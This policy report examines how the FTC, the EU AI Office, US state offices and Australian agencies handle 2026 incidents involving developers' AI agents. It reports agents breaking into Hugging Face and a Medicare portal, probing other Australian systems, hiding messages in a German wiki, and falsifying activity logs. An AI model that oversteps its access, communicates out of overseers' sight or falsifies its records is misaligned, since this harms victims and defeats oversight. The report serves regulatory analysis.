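The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoids some of the limits of a sector regulator because it protects consumers across most of the economy. It is investigating whether AI developers have broken the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, violations can include harm from rogue AI systems, misuse of consumers' data and misleading claims about what a product can do.

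The dates below come from The Indian Express, Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, and Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step in the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Before 21 July | The FTC takes early steps, before OpenAI admits its part in the Hugging Face breach |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms the inquiry |
| 14 October | It sends Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each over 50 pages long |
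| 26 October | It requires Anthropic executives to testify and makes similar demands of people at other AI companies |
| 4 November | It has announced no action against either company and no date for the testimony |

The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. They are compulsory, so the FTC can obtain evidence that METR and Redwood Research saw only with OpenAI's permission. Infobae reports that METR is also part of the inquiry. Including METR could help the FTC learn what the outside researchers found, but developers may be less willing to invite such researchers if the FTC can then demand their records.

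#### Why it is slow in an emergency

The FTC sent its demands 85 days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face breach, and companies then need time to answer. In 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about AI partnerships within 45 days. Those orders were for a market study rather than an investigation of wrongdoing, but they give some idea of the agency's normal pace.

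Meeting the legal tests also takes time. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. To prove deception, the FTC must find a misleading claim that would matter to consumers. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering both. The FTC might win a case about OpenAI's advertising without explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

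The FTC can move faster in urgent cases by asking a federal court for a temporary order, and it has often used this power against frauds. But it would first need evidence that a company was breaking the law or about to break it. In the early days of the Hugging Face breach, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified the right company.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, does not fully share other agencies' view that agents can misbehave on their own. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. This view is sensible for liability, because it stops a company from blaming its own product, but it is less helpful for finding the cause. OpenAI had instructed its agents to solve a test, and investigators still had to explain why hundreds of them tried to do so by attacking another company.

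The inquiry may still change how developers behave. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. That is a good reason for the FTC to keep holding developers to account, which can take months, while another body deals with the emergency.

### When a sector regulator should lead

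A sector regulator should lead when a firm it licenses runs the agent and the harm stays within the regulator's field. If a British bank's own agent started making payments that nobody had authorised, the FCA could restrict the bank's business, question its managers and make sure customers got their money back. The FCA would need the AI Security Institute's help to examine the model, but there would be little reason for another body to lead.

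But at first, nobody may know whether an incident meets those conditions. A bank could report strange payments hours before a hospital finds the same agent in its records. Governments should therefore agree in advance that the sector regulator starts the response and hands it over as soon as the agent turns up in another sector or proves to belong to a company the regulator does not supervise. After the handover, the regulator should keep making decisions about its own sector, including which hospital or payment systems staff can safely switch off.

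## Regulators of AI developers: the EU AI Office and US state offices

A bank's regulator can order the bank to shut out an AI agent, but it has no authority over the developer running the agent. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate developers directly. The European Commission can now demand evidence from a developer, examine its model and restrict the model's sale. The state laws require developers to report certain incidents, but the offices that receive the reports cannot stop a model.

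### The EU's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that put models with many possible uses on the European market. Only the European Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the act.

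Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the act classes as posing a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers have had this duty since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

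The act doesn't define undue delay. A code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for the developers that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
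| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has only the general duty to report without undue delay.

The deadline for reporting a break-in is shorter than for reporting a death, probably because an intrusion may still be spreading. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, after the worst was over. As with CISA's planned rule, a useful warning would have depended on OpenAI reporting the earlier takeover of its own server, for which the five-day deadline would have fallen between 10 and 12 July.

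The Commission can use Article 91 to request documents and information. A request must give its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding, and a developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts. METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they examined, whereas experts working for the AI Office would have legal backing. But the office must consult a board of national representatives before starting an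 evaluation.

The European Commission's *Article 93* comes closest to a power to halt a model. It lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition, so as written, the Commission could take that stronger step sooner.

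Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the outlet that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

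### Do these powers cover a test that goes wrong?

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is uncertain how far this exemption limits the Commission's powers, which matters because many of the control incidents of 2026 happened during tests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could hardly rely on the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. But it could argue that the Commission has no power to withdraw its in-house research model, because that model was not on sale.

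The Commission might reply that agents attacking a real company are no longer just part of a test. The code of practice supports this view because it calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot widen the law. The Commission has not yet needed to win this argument because OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their test incidents anyway.

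### What the AI Office has done since August

The Commission heard about the summer's incidents before its new powers began. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. If so, the Commission knew of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach by 21 July, although OpenAI's published accounts don't mention telling the Commission.

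The AI Office first used its formal powers on 29 August. Mondaq reports that the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, topics that have little to do with control incidents.

By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German wiki edited by software developers. Four researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used the site as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether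 OpenAI filed it before the researchers published their findings.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she called information requests the usual first step and said formal investigations were also possible.

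These questions went out 108 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The FTC, which has no special law on AI, took 85 days to send its demands. The Commission was faster with its general questions in August, but it still had to ask how many incidents took place in Europe. Under the act, developers have to report only serious incidents, so the AI Office could receive every required report and still miss a pattern of smaller incidents.

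### Could the AI Office act within hours?

The AI Office probably could not respond quickly enough to a misbehaving agent, though the law is only part of the reason. Article 93 allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure, but does not require one. In a clear emergency, the Commission might be able to request a restriction within days, but that would still be too slow for agents like those at Hugging Face. The act does not require the AI Office to keep anyone on duty at night, and even the code's shortest deadline is two days.

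The office is also short of people who could study an agent's transcripts. The Commission counted about 125 staff there in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and their work covers the whole act. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff that year.

Its staff have had less practice with the newest models too. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the company's Mythos model, which UK AISI had already tested, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation, so it no longer depends entirely on such offers. Its staff will need longer to build the experience that makes access useful in an emergency.

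### The three state offices

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to use the same basic template for regulating frontier AI. The laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

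| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
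| What the office may do | Review reports, pass them to other public bodies, publish a yearly summary | Receive reports, make rules, enforce parts of the law | Review reports, pass them to other public bodies, publish a yearly summary |

The laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds:

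- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

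New York's office looks most like a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can make rules. It will enforce some of the duties on large developers, while the state attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk. The office sits within a financial regulator, so it may know little about AI models at first, but it should be able to learn from colleagues whose job is to inspect companies.

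California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) cannot fine anyone. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. To win over opponents, lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Illinois has since required such audits of large developers.

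None of the three laws gives its office the power to halt a model. California came closest to requiring developers to keep a way to shut their models down when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the Hugging Face breach was an obvious first test for SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

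Snow was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the rule on deception applied. OpenAI's test measured hacking and was not designed to tempt models into deceiving the company, yet a report by METR and Redwood Research, published 16 days after Snow spoke, found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials might reasonably disagree about that. If the breach had counted, the company would have had until 4 August to report it in California. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July.

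In 2025, lawmakers narrowed some parts of the definition to cover only incidents that cause actual harm. As a result, Cal OES may not hear about most near-misses, even though these would give it the most time to act.

OpenAI now wants a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for models in training or evaluation to be monitored for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would address a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but not a false police tip or an unwanted visa application, because the agents sent those through public forms.

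It is also hard to know whether developers are following the existing law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general relies on whistleblowers and the press. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, raised a similar concern in August, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Cal OES must give the legislature its first summary of incidents on 1 January 2027, but the summary may contain little because the threshold is so high.

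### Should an emergency manager handle AI incidents?

California and Illinois both chose an emergency agency to receive reports. Such agencies routinely deal with things they are not experts in. In a wildfire, Cal OES has to get the fire service, police, hospitals and power companies working together and make sure each has what it needs, which doesn't require knowing more about fire than the fire service does.

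The same skills would be useful in a serious control incident. If an agent disabled hospital computers in three counties, Cal OES could help move patients and find spare equipment before anyone knew whether a person had directed the agent. Its warning centre is staffed at all hours (California Senate, 2023), and neither CAISSI nor the AI Office appears to have an equivalent. Cal OES also doesn't test models, so it would never have to investigate its own mistakes as UK AISI did.

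SB 53 makes little use of these strengths. A report that arrives 15 days after a developer discovers an incident is useful for keeping records, but not for managing an emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, which could be a local police department. The law does not require the developer to call the warning centre, so the most urgent cases may bypass the office best prepared to coordinate a response. California could easily fix this by requiring developers to call the warning centre in these cases.

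Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* shows that ordinary reports come in through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Cyber specialists are a sensible choice for reading reports about a break-in, but they may be less likely to see why it matters that a model invented a witness to a murder.

The lack of AI expertise is harder to overcome. In a wildfire, Cal OES can get independent advice from fire chiefs and state scientists about what will happen next. In a control incident, the people who know the model best usually work for its developer. To check the claim that a breach fell below the threshold, Cal OES would have needed to see the transcripts and find someone who could interpret them.

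Cal OES has begun to gain some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, now works there. The report recommends that California ensure developers give it enough information about serious incidents, and treats the sorting of incoming reports as an important early choice. One or two specialists could probably do that sorting, but investigating hundreds of agents would take a larger team, which Cal OES would have to borrow from CAISSI or a university under an agreement made in advance.

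An emergency manager also relies on other agencies to use their powers. A fire chief can order people out of a building, but no Californian agency has an equivalent power over an AI developer. State law gives the governor emergency powers in conditions of "extreme peril" to life and property. These might justify switching off a data centre in a disaster, but like Britain's emergency regulations, they would be far too drastic for most of the incidents so far.

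### Would developers tell a regulator less?

Events in 2026 only partly support the worry that developers will report less to a body that can fine them. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission about their incidents shortly before it gained the power to fine them, and OpenAI also filed a report about the German website. But the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen said that companies did not always know what their agents were doing, which suggests that they had not reported some of these incidents because they were unaware of them, but she did not say how many.

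California tries to reassure developers by sending their reports to Cal OES, which cannot fine them, and by exempting the reports from public-records requests. But Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, presumably including the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is already investigating the OpenAI breach. Illinois requires developers to report directly to the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), so their lawyers will probably review each report closely before it is sent.

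A penalty for not reporting an incident has to be large enough to change a developer's behavior. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of what the law defines as a large developer. The EU's maximum of 3% is a much stronger deterrent. Illinois's audits may do more good than a higher fine, since an auditor with access to the company's records could notice an incident that nobody had reported. The EU's anonymous channel for company insiders could also reveal such incidents.

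### Could federal law override the states?

The state offices may not keep these powers. The White House has issued an order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a court could strike one down, and some bills before Congress would override state AI laws.

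California allows Cal OES to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If Congress passed such a rule, the public would lose little and developers would have fewer forms to fill in. It would be much worse for Congress to block the state laws without replacing them, because they are the only US laws written specifically to make developers report this kind of incident.

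Without a federal rule, a developer could soon have to report the same incident to two emergency agencies, a financial department and at least one attorney general. California and Illinois allow their agencies to share reports with the federal government but don't require them to, so CISA might not learn of an incident even if three states had the details.

### What the victim can expect

The EU's model rules give the Commission power over the provider but do little for an organisation harmed by the provider's agent. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. Only companies that build their own AI systems on a model can formally complain about its provider. A hospital that suffered an intrusion could not use either route to argue that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion. It would have to seek help from its national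 cyber agency, which may not have seen the developer's report.

California is slightly more open, since anyone can report a critical safety incident through the Cal OES portal. But the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which a victim can hardly answer without knowing whose model was involved or what it was trying to do. Cal OES is also free to ignore reports from the public, although it must review those from developers.

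Both problems have the same fairly simple remedy. When a developer's report names a victim, the office that receives it should have to pass the details within hours to a cyber agency that can help, without first deciding whether anyone broke the law. The AI Office could spend the following weeks examining the model and, if necessary, restricting it, which is the work its powers suit best.

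## The Medicare portal breach in Australia: when the developer is abroad

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Several Australian bodies could help repair the portal, but an American company held the agent's records and controlled the test. None of those bodies had a ready way to make the company hand over the records or stop the agent.

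### From the break-in to the hearing

The agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. OpenAI sets such questions so that its models learn to find and interpret published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI never meant to release this experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

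Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November. Early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

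OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later by Stone's (2026) count in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. It was reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. It then took another 30 days to tell Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, but a month is hard to justify when OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning in one email. The company later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's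 security team knew about the breach by then, though Altman may not have.

OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. OpenAI's staff wrote that they were reporting "a security vulnerability", offered a briefing and signed off with "Best", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The email explained that a model had got into the server, but it looked much like an ordinary tip from a researcher.

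Services Australia staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cyber incidents nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology at a parliamentary hearing.

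### What the agent reached

The agent probably saw nobody's personal data, because the portal holds only aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Albanese said the government believed the same, but we don't have to rely on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI's account of what else the agent took changed. In the September email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public statement later that month, it said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and had written files to the server. A victim who believes the first account might leave stolen credentials in use.

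OpenAI's models had also visited other Australian sites:

- In New South Wales, a model used the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool and received configuration details and system logs.
- In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been open to them.
- A model researching wildfires sent specially crafted queries to a parks service database in New South Wales to work out details of its structure that were not meant to be public.

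OpenAI says no individual medical or criminal records were involved. But its tests had reached systems belonging to the federal government and two states, and no single victim could have seen this pattern in its own logs.

### The Australian bodies with a claim

**Services Australia** was the victim and did most of the early work. Its security centre runs day and night, which helped once staff had read the email. The agency could ask OpenAI for evidence, and OpenAI offered some, but the agency had no regulatory power over the company. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion in June.

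The **Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)** is Australia's signals intelligence agency, and its cyber centre helps organisations deal with intrusions. Services Australia told ASD about the breach on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 11 August, coincidentally the day OpenAI discovered the breach, ASD (2026) had published a notice about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, and repeated its warning that agents may find loopholes to reach a goal. ASD can help secure a server, but it does not regulate OpenAI or any other AI developer.

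The **National Cyber Security Coordinator** comes closest to being a lead body. The coordinator brings federal agencies, states and companies together after a major cyber incident, and so could have dealt with all the affected sites at once. But the coordinator was among the officials who learned of the breach only after nine days, four days later than ASD. The coordinator's office also relies mainly on information that companies share voluntarily. The home affairs minister has stronger emergency powers over critical infrastructure, but these cover assets in Australia, not a test on a developer's machines abroad.

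The privacy commissioner has the strongest formal powers over OpenAI. The commissioner can demand information from foreign companies that do business in Australia and ask a court for large penalties. But these powers exist to protect personal information, and the agent apparently took none. The government did not list the commissioner among the bodies that carried out its review of the breach. If the agent had reached patient records, the commissioner would have had a clear case, but a privacy investigation still might not have explained why the agent broke in.

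Australia's AI Safety Institute is the natural body to ask that question. It has A$30 million in funding and advises other regulators, but has no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. It is also new to the work. Its first publication, released in August 2026, covered the risks that arise when different organisations' AI agents interact, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The Gradient Institute, an outside research body, wrote the report for the institute.

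If the police had opened a criminal investigation, Australia could have asked the US Justice Department to obtain OpenAI's records under a treaty between the two countries. Such requests usually take months, but they don't require the company's consent. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles had said the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. Prosecutors would probably have faced the same problem as in the United States, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

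### What a victim country can do alone

The table divides the six response tasks between Australia and the country where the developer is based.

| Task | What Australia could do alone | What it needed from OpenAI or the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Keep a contact point that someone watches at all hours | A prompt and accurate notice |
| Find the cause | Find the flaw in the portal and study the server's logs | The agent's transcripts and training records |
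| Stop the agent | Block it from Australian systems | An end to the test |
| Help victims | Repair servers and replace passwords | A full list of what the agent took |
| Hold those responsible to account | Question executives who agree to appear; apply Australian law | Evidence held in America |
| Publish lessons | Publish its own review | Permission to publish OpenAI's confidential findings |

An agent can be hard to block. OpenAI's agents used outside browsing and download services to collect statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so blocking OpenAI's own internet addresses might not have stopped them. The institute's access controls worked, but the agent then moved on to the Medicare portal.

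Nobody in Australia had to stop the agent, because the government learned of the breach almost three months later. If the agent had still been active, officials would have had to persuade OpenAI to end the run. Kwon told the hearing that staff can now stop training when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This is useful, but the company still decides whether to stop.

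Australia could have done more on the last task. The prime minister's department reviewed the breach with ASD, the coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and others. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld its findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Some technical details may need to stay secret, but other agencies can't learn much from the recommendations without knowing what went wrong.

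A developer's home government can help a foreign victim only if it can get the facts itself, and the US government would not necessarily have known more about the portal breach than Australia's did. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer.

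### What Australia plans to require

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their choice, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government announced plans for such a duty and for a new AI safety regulator to enforce it. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

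Under the planned law, developers would have to notify the government "rapidly", control security during development as well as after release, and allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government has not yet decided how fast "rapidly" is, which incidents count or which companies the law covers. With a 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI discovered the breach, Australia would have learned of it by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. To do that, the law would have to make developers monitor their tests properly, which the planned duty on security controls might do.

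The duties would apply to companies that "wish to operate in Australia", so Australia's leverage would be access to its market. The EU has similar leverage over foreign developers, but Australia has less because its market is much smaller. OpenAI has Australian customers and would have good reason to comply, but a developer with no customers there could ignore the regulator. The government hopes to gain more "access and influence" by persuading companies to train models in Australia, where its agencies could physically reach the machines.

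Ministers are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a developer whose model did something harmful if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but they would still need the developer's records to show what steps it had taken. The offence would therefore work best alongside a duty to preserve and hand over transcripts.

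The threat of punishment could make companies slower to report incidents. Australia already limits how regulators may use some information that victims of a cyber incident volunteer, and the review recommended exploring similar protection for AI incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee's final report went further, proposing that regulators should not be able to impose penalties using information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but could still investigate independently. That seems a fair compromise, though a company's lawyers may argue that the regulator would not have begun its investigation without the company's report.

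The committee also wants evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Companies that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would suit a small country, which can't put its own experts in every laboratory. But it leaves Australia relying on the American and British institutes, neither of which can compel a developer to grant access. The British institute's trouble getting access to new American models in September shows how quickly this arrangement could fail.

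Australia would also need people to do the work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate serious incidents. Without such people, the regulator could receive OpenAI's transcripts and still have to accept the company's explanation of them.

### When should one state tell another?

In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly when a nuclear accident may spread radioactive material across borders. No general treaty of this kind covers AI agents. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox was the only formal notice Australia received.

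The United States has begun to set up something similar with China. Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. Such a channel could be valuable if a Chinese agency found an American agent in its network and mistook it for an attack by the US government. But it connects only those two countries, and they can't use it to warn each other about an incident that a developer has kept to itself.

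The international network of AI institutes, which includes Australia and the United States, was set up for research and joint testing rather than for passing on warnings, and most of its members have neither legal powers nor emergency staff. Britain and Australia have a separate agreement to share knowledge about AI capabilities and exchange staff between their institutes. These contacts would help an Australian official find someone who understands a model, but only if the official already knows there has been an incident.

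ASD and the NSA have worked together for decades, and the two countries' cyber agencies talk regularly, so Australia does not need a new hotline to Washington. It would gain more from a simple American rule requiring developers to tell one federal body as soon as they discover that an agent has entered someone else's system. That body would then have a day to contact the victim's government, and could pass that government's requests for transcripts, or for the agent to be stopped, to the developer. In Australia, it should call the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who can alert the affected agencies and states at once.

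## Proposals for a new office that could halt a model

Even if Australia's request to stop an agent reached the right official in Washington, that official could only ask the developer to comply. Congress has never passed a law specifically to let officials order a developer to suspend a misbehaving agent, and the export rule that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June had a different purpose. In the second half of 2026, members of the House of Representatives proposed three ways to authorize such orders.

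- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day.
- Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement is *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

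| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director | Not stated |
| What triggers the power? | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | "A serious and immediate danger" |
| What can the official order? | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Anything from blocking one account to a complete shutdown | Stop the model |
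| How long does it last? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated | Not stated |
| How can the company appeal? | Hearing at the department, then a federal court | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | "Due process", without details |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day | Not stated |

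Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly create a new office, and its head would merely advise on a halt.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping someone develop or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because the thresholds apply to potential harm, the Secretary could act before any deaths occurred.

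The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide the case. To keep the model suspended after the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings.

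A court could review only the final order, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never consider the evidence.

The Secretary could issue precise orders that stop one use of a model, block certain users or allow the model to run only with particular safeguards. An order would also cover modified copies of the model unless it specified otherwise. This is a clear improvement on the June export directive.

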